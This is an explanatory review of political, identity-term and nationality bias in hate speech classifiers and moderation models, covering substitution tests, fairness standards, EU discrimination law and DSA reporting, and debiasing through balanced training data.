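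The right-wing tweets mentioned Merkel often, so the right-wing classifier was trained on many examples of her name with the harmless label. "Kanzler", the German word for chancellor, never occurred in the left-wing classifier's harmless tweets, and it raised the score there too. A shortage of harmless examples also explains the high scores for "gay" in the Wikipedia data.

Too many harmless examples of a word can also make a classifier miss offensive text that contains it. "Gutmensch", roughly "do-gooder", is a term used mostly by right-wing Germans to disparage opponents. In an offensive tweet about "Gutmenschen", the word had a SHAP value of 0.45 for the left-wing classifier but only 0.09 for the right-wing one, which gave the tweet a score of 0.09 and missed it. The word and its variants occurred 54 times in the right-wing data and 38 times in the left-wing data. That difference seems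 small for such a large gap between the classifiers, so other words probably contributed.

These two examples were chosen because one of the classifiers got each of them wrong. Overall, F1 was 84.8 for the classifier trained with neutral tweets, 83.1 with left-wing tweets and 78.7 with right-wing tweets. These scores are hard to compare because each classifier was tested on harmless tweets from the same source as those in its training data. The right-wing classifier's lower score may only mean that right-wing tweets were harder to tell apart from the offensive ones.

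Wich and colleagues say that right-wing hate speech may have been overrepresented among the offensive tweets, which would produce that result. They also did not check whether the political tweets were harmless, but assumed that a tweet still available within a network was acceptable to its members. Garg and colleagues were not convinced by the use of political tweets only as non-toxic examples, because real political bias would affect the offensive examples too.

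A language model can also acquire a political slant before anyone trains it to detect hate. *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (2023) compared hate speech classifiers built on models with different political leanings. In its examples, the left-leaning classifiers caught a post denying that same-sex marriage was possible and another insulting Muslims. The right-leaning ones missed both but caught a post mocking a "typical white guy" and one calling for people to burn down religious places, including the Vatican. These examples were chosen to illustrate disagreements, so they don't show how often the classifiers disagree.

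### OpenAI's moderation of remarks about liberals and conservatives

The best-known claim of political bias in a commercial moderation service comes from *Danger in the Machine* (Rozado, 2023). The Manhattan Institute, a conservative American think tank, published it on March 14, 2023. Rozado combined group names with 356 negative adjectives and 19 sentence templates to make 6,764 sentences about each group, and sent them to the version of OpenAI's moderation service running in January 2023.

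The service flagged negative comments about liberals as hateful more often than the same comments about conservatives, and comments about Democrats more often than comments about Republicans. Results were similar with other templates and with lists of 26 to 820 adjectives, so the gap did not depend on a few unusual words. The service also flagged insults to women more often than insults to men.

All the sentences were derogatory, so the type of error depends on how hate speech is defined. If the definition excludes attacks on political groups, every hate flag on these sentences was a false positive, and the service made more of these errors on comments about liberals. If the definition includes such attacks, the service missed more hate against conservatives. The service treated the two groups unequally under either definition, but the test gives no evidence that it flagged neutral sentences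 such as "My neighbour is a liberal".

Rozado describes the service as generally giving more protection to groups that the political left regards as disadvantaged. Liberals and Democrats were an exception, because they also got more protection but are not generally seen as disadvantaged. Training data could explain the extra protection for liberals more simply. In OLID, tweets found by searching for "liberals" were offensive more often than those found by searching for "conservatives". A classifier trained on similar data could give higher scores to insults about liberals even if nobody who built it had a political preference.

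That explanation is only a possibility, since there is no evidence that OpenAI's training data had the same imbalance. OpenAI has also replaced the model since Rozado tested it, so the result may not hold for the current service. It may not apply to other companies' systems either, because the seven systems that Fasching and Lelkes compared disagreed widely about the same sentences.

### Language models with an assigned political identity

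A website that moderates with a prompted language model can change the model's political outlook without retraining it. Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation* using personas, which are short descriptions of a person the model is told to play. The personas ranged from schoolteachers and musicians to political activists, according to the University of Queensland's *How AI bias can creep into online content moderation* (2026).

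Researchers had each of six models answer a 62-question political test as 200,000 different personas. The test places answers on an economic scale from left to right and a social scale from libertarian to authoritarian. For each model, the researchers selected 400 personas with extreme results and had the model classify posts as those personas.

One set of posts consisted of 688 Reddit comments attacking political groups. The dataset's creators had labelled all of them hateful. These are the percentages that three models flagged with left-wing and right-wing personas:

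| Group attacked | Llama 3.1 8B (left / right) | Qwen2.5 32B (left / right) | Llama 3.1 70B (left / right) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 66.4 / 47.9 | 54.0 / 37.3 | 69.6 / 51.0 |
| Democrats | 54.8 / 41.5 | 49.8 / 44.4 | 64.9 / 49.0 |
| Left-wingers | 60.5 / 42.0 | 48.4 / 35.1 | 61.2 / 41.4 |
| Conservatives | 56.2 / 42.0 | 43.4 / 50.9 | 53.9 / 61.6 |
| Republicans | 51.2 / 40.6 | 45.1 / 51.4 | 55.5 / 68.0 |
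| Right-wingers | 56.6 / 42.5 | 44.1 / 50.4 | 63.1 / 75.9 |

The smallest model flagged more posts when given a left-wing persona, whichever side the posts attacked. The two larger models caught more hate against the persona's own side. With a right-wing persona, for example, the largest model caught more hate against Republicans but less against Democrats. Civelli and colleagues suggest that this effect grows with model size, but Qwen and Llama also differ in other ways, and three models are too few to establish a trend.

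This test could only measure missed hate, because it had no harmless posts. A second test used 10,000 hateful and harmless statements about groups such as women and Muslims. Personas hardly changed overall accuracy in the second test. The largest Llama model was right 78.9% of the time with authoritarian right-wing personas and 77.9% with libertarian left-wing ones.

The model's accuracy was similar with both kinds of persona, but its errors differed. The published precision and recall figures imply that with the first kind, it wrongly flagged about 20% of the harmless statements and missed about 26% of the hateful ones. With the second, it wrongly flagged more harmless statements (about 24%) but missed fewer hateful ones (about 17%).

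Debevc and colleagues found fairly small effects in eight newer models from the Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families. They used 13,320 texts about ten groups, half of them hateful, and varied the political role and the wording of the prompt. When the role or its wording changed, the average probability of hate had a standard deviation of at most 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1. Rephrasing the instructions produced a standard deviation of 0.06 to 0.10 for most models, so the politics of the role did not clearly matter more than ordinary changes in wording.

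The two studies' results may be compatible, because none of Debevc and colleagues' ten groups was political and they averaged the probability over all the groups. If a left-wing role raised the probability by 0.10 for attacks on liberals and lowered it by 0.10 for attacks on conservatives, the average would not change. Civelli and colleagues also found only small changes on posts about non-political groups. They found large differences when posts attacked the persona's political allies or opponents.

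Models given a political role do not always express the politics it describes. When Debevc and colleagues gave the same political test to models in an authoritarian left-wing role, the answers usually moved left on economic questions but did not become reliably authoritarian on social ones. Some models' longer answers favored rehabilitating criminals instead of punishing them. Website operators who assigned such a role to a moderation model could not predict from the description alone which posts it would flag.

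## Place names, nationalities and names that suggest a country

"Lagos", "Nigerian" and "Chinedu" all point to the same country, but they are different cues. Lagos is a place, "Nigerian" describes people, and Chinedu is a first name common in Nigeria. A classifier could react to one of them and ignore the other two, so each needs its own substitution test:

| Cue | Sentence | With the cue swapped |
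|---|---|---|
| Place name | The bakery in Lagos opens at six | The bakery in Leeds opens at six |
| Nationality word | My Nigerian neighbour bakes bread | My British neighbour bakes bread |
| Personal name | Chinedu bakes bread | Oliver bakes bread |

Place names and nationalities also differ under the definition of hate speech. An insult to Nigerians attacks people for their nationality, while an insult to Lagos may only be a complaint about the city's traffic. But people often use a place name to refer to the people who live there. *NaijaHate* (2024), a dataset of tweets from Nigeria, gives "North" as the target of the tweet "My hate for northern people keeps growing". *HateXScore* (2026), a set of measures for judging explanations of hate speech verdicts, lists country names such as "iran" and "israel" among the groups that hate speech can target. By that list, a headline about Iran attacking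 Israel mentions two target groups, although it is about two states.

### Personal names from different countries

Barriere and Cifuentes (2024), in *A Study of Nationality Bias in Names and Perplexity*, tested four widely used Twitter classifiers for sentiment, emotion, hate speech and offensive language. They used a program to find people's names in 8,891 random English tweets, then replaced each name with a common one from a particular country, keeping the person's gender. They made 50 variants of each tweet per country. They refer to "country names" in the abstract, but they swapped people's names, such as Matthieu and Sophie, not the word "France".

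These are some of the changes in the number of flagged tweets, compared with the original tweets:

| Names from | Hate flags | Offensive flags |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | +23.5% | +4.8% |
| United States | +22.0% | +6.1% |
| Germany | +19.0% | +3.3% |
| India | +10.0% | −1.6% |
| Turkey | +7.5% | −0.3% |
| Hungary | +6.5% | −2.1% |
| Morocco | +2.0% | −4.9% |

The rise of 23.5% for British names is a relative change in a small number. The number of tweets classified as not hateful fell by only about 0.2%. Every tweet that left that class must have joined the hateful one, so if H is the original number of hateful predictions and N the number of non-hateful ones:

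0.235 × H = 0.002 × N

H is therefore less than 1% of all the tweets, and British names added about two hate flags per 1,000 tweets. By the same calculation, American names added four or five offensive-language flags per 1,000 tweets, so the 6.1% rise in offensive flags was larger in absolute terms than the 22% rise in hate flags.

The hate results may also depend on very few tweets. The changes for all 15 countries in the published table are multiples of 0.5%, as would be expected if the classifier flagged only four of the original tweets that contained a name. Four tweets have 200 variants per country, so each extra flag would be a 0.5% increase. British names would then have caused 47 extra flags, which could all have come from a single borderline tweet that was flagged with 47 of its 50 British names.

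Names from every country raised the number of hate flags, so the replacement itself probably caused part of the rise. Barriere and Cifuentes acknowledge that a random name can make a tweet slightly unnatural, and 12% of the 100 detected names they checked were not people's names. Comparing countries avoids some of these problems. British names got 21% more hate flags than Moroccan names, but the tweets had no labels, so nobody knows how many of those flags were wrong.

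The direction of the effect also depends on the classifier. Moroccan names reduced the number of offensive flags, but they made the emotion classifier label 60% more tweets as angry.

#### How familiar the name is

Barriere and Cifuentes suggest that the classifiers respond to how familiar a name is to the language model they were built on. They measured this with perplexity, which is higher when a text is more surprising to the model:

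log-perplexity(S) = − Σ log P(wᵢ | the other words in S)

The program hides each word of the sentence in turn, and the model estimates the probability of that word from the other words. A rare name gets a low probability, which raises the total.

Among variants of the same tweet, the correlation between perplexity and positive sentiment was −0.14, so tweets with unfamiliar names seemed slightly less positive. Perplexity's correlation with hate and with offensive language was only about 0.02, so familiarity explains almost none of the differences in hate flags between variants. It does not explain the differences between countries either. If unfamiliar names made a tweet look hateful, Moroccan names should have caused more flags than British ones, but they did not.

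English names may instead be more common in the insults the classifier learned from. ElSherief and colleagues found that names such as Scott and Katie were typical of hateful tweets aimed at individuals. This explanation would fit the results, but Barriere and Cifuentes did not test it.

Perplexity correlated more strongly with the hate label when the whole tweet was in an unfamiliar language. The correlation was 0.23 for tweets machine-translated into Basque and 0.22 for Maori, compared with 0.03 for English. The classifier may therefore flag some tweets in these languages only because their words were rare in its training data.

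### Nationality words and local insults

Perspective gave "You are a Tamilian!" a toxicity score of 0.74 and "You are a Californian!" a score of 0.17, as Ghosh, Jurgens and colleagues (2021) report in *Detecting Cross-Geographic Biases in Toxicity Modeling on Social Media*. Tamilians are Tamil-speaking people, mostly from southern India. Perspective also gave "Madarchod, let it go!" a score of 0.10, but gave the same sentence 0.97 when the Hindi word was replaced with its English equivalent, "motherfucker".

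Ghosh and colleagues looked for such words without starting from a list of groups. They used 73 million tweets from 2018 and 2019 from India, Pakistan, Nigeria, Ghana, Jamaica, Mexico and the Philippines. For each country, they looked for words that were more common in tweets that Perspective rated toxic than in its other tweets. They then compared equal numbers of toxic tweets from all seven countries and kept the words that appeared more often than expected in one country's toxic tweets. This removed swear words that are common everywhere and left between 260 words for Jamaica and 666 for India.

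A word can be on such a list without raising any scores, for example because people often abuse the group it names. Ghosh and colleagues therefore put the nouns and names into 33 template sentences in place of "person". The original scores of these templates ranged from 0.05 for "The person is there" to 0.89 for "Person sucks". Each word thus had 33 new scores, and a clustering algorithm grouped words with similar scores. The Indian words fell into four clusters:

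| Effect on the templates | Examples |
|---|---|
| Raises scores most in the middle of the range | "indian", "pakistani", "italian", "muslim" |
| Raises all scores to a high level | "morons", "bastards", "scum" |
| Raises low scores but has less effect on high ones | "terrorist", "corrupt", "presstitute" |
| Has little effect | "wife", "country", "congi" |

"Presstitute" is an insult to journalists, and "congi" is a slur for supporters of India's Congress party. Perspective scored both too low, while it raised scores for ordinary nationality words. These mistakes can't be found from the clusters alone, since "congi" is in the same cluster as "wife". Someone who knows the local meaning has to decide which words are insults.

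Ghosh and colleagues recruited 25 people in each country to rate how offensive the words were, except in Jamaica, where recruitment failed. Indian raters found the cluster with "indian" no more offensive than the cluster with "wife", but found the cluster with "presstitute" more offensive than either. The Nigerian results were less clear. Raters found the cluster with "africans" more offensive than the words that barely affected Perspective's scores, but that cluster also included "junkie" and "maggot".

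Some increases for nationality words may be justified. Many templates with mid-range scores are hostile, such as "I really dislike person", which scored 0.45. Replacing "person" with "Indian" turns personal dislike into hostility towards a nationality, so a hate speech detector should raise the score. An increase is a clear error only in harmless sentences such as "You are a Tamilian!".

The association between these words and toxicity seems to come partly from pretraining. Ghosh and colleagues trained a classifier on Civil Comments and identified 120 affected words. When they deleted every training comment containing any of those words, the average BPSN AUC fell from 0.88 to 0.86, so false positives became slightly more likely. Steed and colleagues also found evidence of this in an experiment with RoBERTa.

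#### Naming the speaker's nationality

A nationality word can also change how a language model classifies a sentence when the word describes the speaker rather than the target. In *Who Speaks Matters*, Malik, Ng and colleagues (2024) put "The Indian person said" in front of each of 3,000 sentences. They did the same for British, Singaporean, Jamaican and African-American speakers. The added words changed about 2% of GPT-4 Turbo's classifications, 3% to 4% of Llama 3 70B's, 10% to 13% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's, and 12% to 24% of Llama 3 8B's.

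Some of these changes probably have nothing to do with nationality, because the added phrase also turns a statement into a quotation. Malik and colleagues did not test "The person said" for comparison. But the quotation cannot explain why Llama 3 8B changed 23% of its verdicts for Indian speakers and 13% for British ones. The paper is inconsistent about whether harmless or hateful verdicts changed more often, so the percentages do not show how many false positives the phrase caused. All four models are also several generations old.

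### Where the training tweets come from

A classifier trained mostly on American and British posts has few chances to learn words such as "congi". *From Languages to Geographies* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 75 hate speech datasets in eight languages and estimated where the users who wrote the English, Arabic and Spanish tweets lived. Most of the users who wrote the English tweets were in the United States and the United Kingdom. Far fewer were in India, Nigeria and Pakistan than those countries' numbers of English speakers would suggest. But the researchers could locate the users for only 8% of the posts in the English datasets, and users in some countries may be more likely to share their location.

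In English, much of the imbalance reflects Twitter's user base. The countries' shares of authors in the datasets had a correlation of 0.99 with their shares of English-speaking Twitter users. In Arabic and Spanish, dataset creators often chose to focus on a particular country. Jordan dominates the Arabic data largely because one very large dataset focused on users there.

The people who label the tweets may come from yet another country. None of the English datasets reported the origin of both its tweets and its annotators. Venezuelans made up 48% of the workers who labelled the Founta tweets, which were used to train many of the classifiers described earlier.

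"Paki" is a racist slur in the United Kingdom but a neutral abbreviation in Pakistan, so a classifier that has learned only the British meaning will wrongly flag Pakistanis who use the word for themselves. In Ghosh and colleagues' results for Pakistan, "paki" was in the same cluster as "fascist" and "murderer".

Tonneau and colleagues expected underrepresented countries to have more false positives and more missed hate, but did not test any classifiers. *HateDay* tests classifiers on English tweets from four countries. It reports average precision, which summarises the share of flags that are correct as the threshold falls and the classifier finds more of the hate. A perfect classifier would score 100%.

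| Country | Perspective | Best open classifier |
|---|---|---|
| India | 42.9% | 7.8% |
| Nigeria | 8.6% | 30.9% |
| United States | 12.3% | 9.8% |
| Kenya | 9.1% | none available |

Coverage cannot be the only cause of these differences, because Perspective did much better on Indian tweets than on American ones. Hate was more common in the Indian sample, which makes a high average precision easier to reach. In the American and Kenyan samples, the highest-scoring tweets were more often merely offensive than hateful. A classifier made for Nigeria did far better there than Perspective, which suggests that local data helps. But only about 0.3% of the 20,000 Nigerian tweets were hateful, so the comparison depends on about 60 hateful tweets.

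A newer language model did not solve the problem. Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026), in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, tested GPT-5.1 on tweets from the same day in eight languages. The model found much of the hate only by also flagging many harmless tweets.

### Place names

There is little direct evidence about place names. Yee and colleagues found country names among the words associated with false positives in Twitter's recommendation filter, but their list does not show whether the names themselves raised the scores.

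No published study appears to have changed only the city, region or country name in a sentence and counted how often the hate speech flag changed. Barriere and Cifuentes' name lists included cities, which their method could have tested, but their published results cover only people's names. *Model-Dependent Moderation* (Fasching and Lelkes, 2025) compares seven systems on 125 groups in 12 categories. The categories include race, religion and immigration status, but not nationality or place.

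Some studies with "geographic" in their titles or measures do not test whether a location changes a model's verdict. Hossain (2025), in *Evaluation of Hate Speech Detection using Large Language Models and Geographical Contextualization*, scored models on how many locations they detected. The best model found 63 of 265.

Other researchers put the country in the model's instructions instead of in the post. In *Personalisation or Prejudice?*, Piot, Martín-Rodilla and Parapar (2026) found that telling language models to judge posts as a person from a particular country significantly changed the models' decisions. In *Hate Personified*, Masud, Singh and colleagues (2024) found that cues about a region in the prompt brought two models' judgements closer to those of people from that region. A moderator in Kenya could use such prompts to adapt a model to local norms, but neither result shows how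 a model treats a harmless post that mentions Nairobi.

No one seems to have directly tested place names during recent wars either, for example by swapping "Israel" and "Palestine" in 2025 or 2026. The closest evidence concerns a nationality word in tweets from 2018 and 2019. In Ghosh and colleagues' Pakistani results, "israelis" was in the same cluster as "indian", and the words in that cluster raised Perspective's scores.

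A useful test would compare "The bakery in Gaza has reopened" with "The bakery in Haifa has reopened", and separately compare "My Palestinian neighbour bakes bread" with "My Israeli neighbour bakes bread".

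## When a false positive is unfair

A classifier that gives "I am a gay man" a high score has identity term bias even if nobody uses the score. Dixon and colleagues distinguish this bias from unfairness, by which they mean harm to society, particularly when a system treats different people differently.

To illustrate the difference, they imagine three uses of a classifier that gives high scores to any comment containing "gay". In the first, a website deletes every comment above a threshold. This makes it harder to discuss subjects where the word naturally comes up, and is unfair to people who want to write about them. In the second, moderators read all comments before publication, starting with the highest scores. Comments containing "gay" then appear sooner, which puts people who wrote without the word at a disadvantage. In the third, moderators read comments in the same order but the website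 publishes them in batches after review, so the order may make no difference to any author.

Real systems can fall between these cases. Twitter's recommendation filter left flagged tweets up but showed them to fewer people. This is a milder harm than deletion, but the person who posted the tweet may never notice it. Many moderators read only the flagged comments. If they sometimes delete a harmless one by mistake, comments about gay people face that risk more often than others.

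### What the rate means for 10,000 posts

Suppose a website automatically removes flagged posts, and 10,000 of its posts contain a group's name. If 5% are hateful, there are 500 hateful posts and 9,500 harmless ones. Two classifiers each catch 90% of the hateful posts but have different false positive rates:

| False positive rate | Hateful posts removed | Harmless posts removed | Removals that are correct |
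|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 450 | 1,900 | 19% |
| 2% | 450 | 190 | 70% |

Both classifiers remove the same amount of hate against the group, but one also removes 1,710 more harmless posts. That one is worse, but it doesn't necessarily single out the group, because it might remove 20% of harmless posts about everything else too. Showing that a classifier is unfair requires a comparison, and there are several ways to make one.

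### Standards that conflict

A substitution standard requires a classifier to treat two sentences alike if they differ only in which group they name. Other standards compare groups by false positive rate or by precision, the share of flags that are correct.

A classifier can meet the substitution standard and still have unequal false positive rates. Suppose it ignores group names and wrongly flags 1% of harmless posts that are calm and 11% of those that are heated. If 40% of the harmless posts about Muslims are heated, but only 10% of those about Buddhists, it flags 5% of the harmless posts about Muslims and 2% of those about Buddhists. A developer could equalise the rates by making the classifier more lenient towards posts about Muslims, but it might then flag a heated sentence about Buddhists and not the same sentence about Muslims. Reducing the errors on all heated posts would avoid this,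 but it is harder.

Equal false positive rates also conflict with equal precision when one group attracts more hate than another. If p is the share of posts about a group that are hateful, r the share of those that the classifier catches, and f the false positive rate, then:

precision = r × p / [ r × p + f × (1 − p) ]

Suppose we apply the better classifier from the example to 10,000 posts about each of two groups, and 5% of the posts about group A and 1% of the posts about group B are hateful.

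| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful posts | 500 | 100 |
| Hateful posts removed (90%) | 450 | 90 |
| Harmless posts removed (2%) | 190 | 198 |
| Removals that are correct | 70% | 31% |

The classifier makes errors at the same rates for both groups, yet its flags are much less reliable for group B. Even if it caught all 100 hateful posts about group B, only 34% of its flags on posts about that group would be correct. Lowering the false positive rate for group B to 0.38% would make precision equal, but the website would then remove harmless posts about group A five times as often as harmless posts about group B. Raising the rate for group A to 10.4% would also make precision equal, but it would remove 800 more harmless posts about the group that already attracts more hate. In practice, only a classifier without false positives could have both equal error rates and equal precision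 for the two groups.

For automatic removal, equal false positive rates seem the most reasonable of these standards, because the author of a harmless post is not responsible for how much hate other people write about the same group. Similarly, Proebsting and colleagues thought marginalised groups were likely to attract more hate speech, and they compared only harmless texts to avoid having to adjust for it. Precision matters more to an administrator who suspends accounts after a few flags and needs to know how far to trust those flags. Substitution tests are most useful for finding out whether the name itself caused an error.

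### Who is harmed

The writer of a removed post is harmed most directly, and often belongs to the group the post names. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) points out in *Bias in Algorithms* (2022) that a Jewish person may use the word "Jew" more often than other people and so lose more posts. Hartmann and colleagues cite research in which wrongful removal of posts about disability led people to censor themselves and withdraw from platforms.

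But the writer may also be a journalist or a friend who does not belong to the group mentioned. Removing the post then deletes a harmless mention of the group and keeps readers from learning what the post said. Most audits cannot tell whether the writer belongs to the group, because they record which group a text mentions but not who wrote it. A false positive rate of 20% for texts about Muslims therefore does not show how many of the wrongly flagged writers are Muslim.

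Politicians and parties have a weaker claim of unfairness than groups defined by race or religion. They seek public power and have to expect criticism, and they usually have other ways to reach an audience. A substitution test is less convincing for them, since comparing someone to Hitler means something different from comparing them to Gandhi. But the writer of a harmless post has the same interest in free expression whether the post names a politician or a religion, and voters have a strong interest in reading posts about politicians. If a platform removed 10% of harmless posts about one party and 2% of those about its rival during an election campaign, writers and voters could reasonably call that unfair.

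EU law gives this claim some support. The EU Charter of Fundamental Rights prohibits discrimination on an open-ended list of grounds that includes political opinion, which could help someone whose posts are removed for supporting a party. Whether it helps a politician whom the posts merely name is less clear. FRA does not include political opinion in its minimum list of grounds that deserve consistent protection. A politician can still be attacked as a member of a protected group, and FRA notes that female politicians often face hate campaigns because they are women.

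### Accepting more false positives

Hate speech that classifiers miss also does serious harm. FRA cites studies linking online hatred to depression and suicide, and says that people who see it or worry about it may speak less freely. A website that tried only to minimise wrongful removals could therefore end up with less speech from the groups it meant to protect.

How many extra false positives this justifies depends on how much more hate the classifier catches. Suppose a lower threshold in the 10,000-post example raises the share of hate caught from 90% to 98% and the false positive rate from 2% to 20%. The website removes 40 more hateful posts and 1,710 more harmless ones, or about 43 harmless posts for each hateful one. With automatic removal, the lower threshold is worthwhile only if one missed hateful post does more harm than 43 wrongful removals. That may be true of a credible threat,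 but it is hardly true of most insults.

FRA accepts that a website could reasonably flag virtually every text containing "Muslim" if well-trained reviewers checked each one carefully before acting. In the example, reviewers would read 2,390 posts instead of 640, which at a minute per post would take about 40 hours instead of 11. If the reviewers made no mistakes and the posts stayed online until they were reviewed, the website would not remove any harmless posts.

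The argument for accepting more false positives also depends on the group harmed by them getting better protection in return. Hartmann and colleagues' audit gives reason to doubt this. The five services wrongly flagged texts about LGBTQIA+ people but also missed implicit hate, especially against the same people. A classifier that reacts to "gay" can flag a harmless introduction and miss an attack that avoids the word. FRA describes a similar problem with antisemitic posts, in which people sometimes write "juice" for "Jews" to avoid detection. Lowering the threshold will catch few such posts if the score depends mainly on the group's usual name.

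### The EU agency's experiment

FRA could not test commercial models the way it wanted, so it had researchers build nine classifiers of offensive speech, three each in English, German and Italian. For each language, they built a word-count model, a neural network that started from existing word representations, and a fine-tuned language model. They trained the English models on the Founta tweets and the Italian models on about 108,000 Facebook posts and tweets that Amnesty International volunteers had labelled.

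The researchers then filled nine sentence templates with identity terms to make over 7,300 test sentences in English and about twice as many in each of the other languages. About half the sentences were offensive. On average, the English models wrongly flagged 60% of the harmless sentences with terms for Muslims, 51% of those with "gay" and 38% of those with "Jew". They missed about 11% to 20% of the offensive sentences with these terms, but about half of those with most other terms.

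The models also disagreed with each other. These are the probabilities of being offensive that the three English models gave to simple statements:

| Sentence | Average | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| I am Muslim | 72% | 28% | 94% |
| I am Jewish | 33% | 5% | 86% |
| I am Buddhist | 11% | 2% | 23% |
| I am Christian | 5% | 2% | 9% |

The 86% for "I am Jewish" came from the fine-tuned language model, the most advanced of the three, while the other two gave the sentence less than 10%. (The low scores for "I am Christian" may partly reflect that "Christian" is also a first name.) In Italian, the average score was 90% for a woman saying she was Muslim and 78% for a man. The German models gave all such statements average scores between 18% and 23%, but across all the templates they flagged at least a third of harmless sentences containing the word for "Muslim", "foreigner" or "Roma".

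The same bias can leave another group unprotected. For example, the Italian language model classified a call to kill all Africans as offensive and the same call about Europeans as not offensive, both with very high confidence.

The high rates are now mainly of historical interest, because the language models tested on HateCheck in September 2026 wrongly flagged far fewer neutral mentions. FRA warned that its results might not apply to other classifiers, and said that human review could prevent a biased score from harming anyone.

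### From bias to discrimination in EU law

FRA considers a biased algorithm discriminatory only if the bias relates to a protected characteristic, leads to less favourable treatment and has no adequate justification. A gender bias in the order of a playlist probably fails this test because nobody is clearly worse off. By contrast, FRA reads the EU's rules on equal access to services as covering online platforms, including when they delete posts and especially when they suspend accounts.

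A moderation system would discriminate directly if it used the author's ethnic origin as an input. More often, a rule that looks neutral puts members of a group at a disadvantage, which is indirect discrimination. A classifier that penalises the word "Jew" could discriminate indirectly if Jewish users write the word more often. FRA also describes discrimination by association, in which someone suffers because of another person's characteristic. This might cover a writer outside the group whose post is wrongly flagged, although FRA does not apply the idea to such posts.

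The two EU directives that FRA considers most relevant cover ethnicity and gender. When FRA wrote in 2022, no directive directly covered religion or sexual orientation outside employment. FRA suggests that many comments about Jewish, Muslim or LGBTI people could still fall under the two directives, because discrimination against them mainly affects people of a particular race or gender. This is easier to argue for Jewish people, whom courts may treat as an ethnic group, than for gay people.

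A user who claims discrimination usually has to present enough evidence to make the claim plausible, and statistics from tests can help. FRA says there is no fixed threshold. A rule that disadvantages 85% or 90% of users of one ethnicity would clearly be enough, while smaller gaps depend on the case. The platform then has to show that the difference has another explanation, and it may offer a different fairness measure if that measure is at least as appropriate. The conflict between standards could therefore decide a case, for example if a user points to unequal false positive rates and the platform answers that its flags are equally precise for both groups.

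Contract law offers a remedy that doesn't depend on a protected characteristic. In 2021, Germany's Federal Supreme Court ruled that a platform may ban posts that the law allows, but its terms must promise to tell users promptly when it removes a post and to warn them before it blocks an account. Users must also get a chance to reply and a new decision.

### What platforms must report

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms, requires providers to respect fundamental rights when they enforce their rules, but it sets no maximum false positive rate. Since February 17, 2024, most providers have had to publish yearly reports that include "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of their automated moderation (DSA, quoted in *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, 2026). Micro and small companies are exempt unless they run a very large platform. Very large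 platforms report every six months and break the figures down by official EU language.

*Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (Wei, Zufall and Jia, 2023) argues that "accuracy" is a vague requirement and, taken literally, a poor measure of how well a system finds rare violations. In the 10,000-post example, the classifier with a 20% false positive rate is right about 80.5% of the posts, while a program that flags nothing is right about 95% of them.

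The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) made the requirement more specific. Its template, in use since July 1, 2025, requires providers to report accuracy, precision and recall (the share of violating posts that the system catches) for each moderation system, and to explain how they calculated the figures. A platform cannot estimate recall from removed posts alone, so it also has to check a sample of the posts it left up.

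Very large platforms' first reports on this template were due by the end of February 2026, and their reports for the first half of 2026 were due by the end of August. Smaller providers' first full year under the new system ends on December 31, 2026. The European Commission says the common format makes it easy to compare how many moderation decisions platforms take in areas such as cyber violence, but these counts do not show how many of the decisions were wrong.

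In *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency*, Davy calls the accuracy information that platforms have published under the Act "essentially meaningless". Davy argues that precision reflects users' freedom of expression and recall reflects their safety, and that the law should have required both. Davy overlooks the template, which does require both, although this does not guarantee that the reported figures will be useful.

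Appeals cannot fill the gap either. eucrim's *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* reports that out-of-court dispute bodies overturned platforms' decisions in 52% of the disputes they resolved. That figure covers only cases that users chose to pursue, and Davy notes that some groups are more likely to appeal than others. If a group's members rarely appeal, they could lose many harmless posts that the figure would not reflect.

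The template lists the false positive rate only as an example of what a provider may describe. Providers are expected to report differences in error rates between demographic categories only "where possible", and the template does not specify whether these categories are the groups that posts mention or the groups that users belong to. An overall rate can hide large differences between groups. If 1% of a platform's harmless posts mention Muslims, and the platform removes 20% of those and 1% of the rest, its overall false positive rate is about 1.2%.

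## Methods that reduce reliance on cues

Raising a classifier's threshold removes false positives but makes it miss more hate speech. Developers have therefore tried to make classifiers depend less on single words by changing the training examples, the error that training minimises, or the text the classifier receives. Most published tests used models from 2018 to 2022.

### Changing the training data

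#### Adding harmless mentions

Dixon and colleagues added harmless text containing the identity terms that were most overrepresented in toxic Wikipedia comments. For each term, they added enough to bring the share of toxic examples down to the dataset's average, separately for texts of different lengths. The text came from Wikipedia articles, which they assumed were harmless. They labelled 1,000 examples to check, and 99.5% were harmless.

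Based on the rounded frequencies given earlier, about 370 toxic and 270 harmless training comments contained "gay". Lowering the toxic share of these comments to 9.6% would take roughly 3,200 more harmless examples, more than two thirds of the 4,620 passages added for all the terms. The likelihood ratio for "gay" would then be about 1, so its naive Bayes weight would be close to zero.

More training data can improve a model whatever it contains, so Dixon and colleagues also trained a control with 4,620 random Wikipedia passages:

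| Training data | False positive equality difference | False negative equality difference | AUC, ordinary comments | AUC, template sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 74.13 | 36.73 | 0.960 | 0.952 |
| Random passages added | 77.72 | 36.91 | 0.957 | 0.946 |
| Balanced | 52.94 | 30.73 | 0.959 | 0.960 |

The equality differences are probably totals for ten trained models, so they are useful only for comparison with each other. Balancing lowered the false positive equality difference by 29%, while adding random passages raised it slightly, so the improvement came from the content of the added text rather than the amount.

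The rate of missed toxic comments became more even across terms, but an equality difference does not show whether misses became more or less common. AUC on ordinary comments barely changed, so a large drop in detection is unlikely. Some bias remained, perhaps because encyclopedia articles read differently from comments. A network can learn that encyclopedic prose is harmless without learning that "gay" is harmless in a short comment.

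#### Contrasting templates

An early version of OpenAI's moderation model confidently classified "black women." as hateful. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes how the company tried to correct this with training examples built from templates such as "[subject] is selfish". Using a demographic group as the subject made a hateful example, and using an object such as "black blanket" made a harmless one. The examples were meant to teach the model that neither a negative word nor a group's name is enough by itself to make a text hateful.

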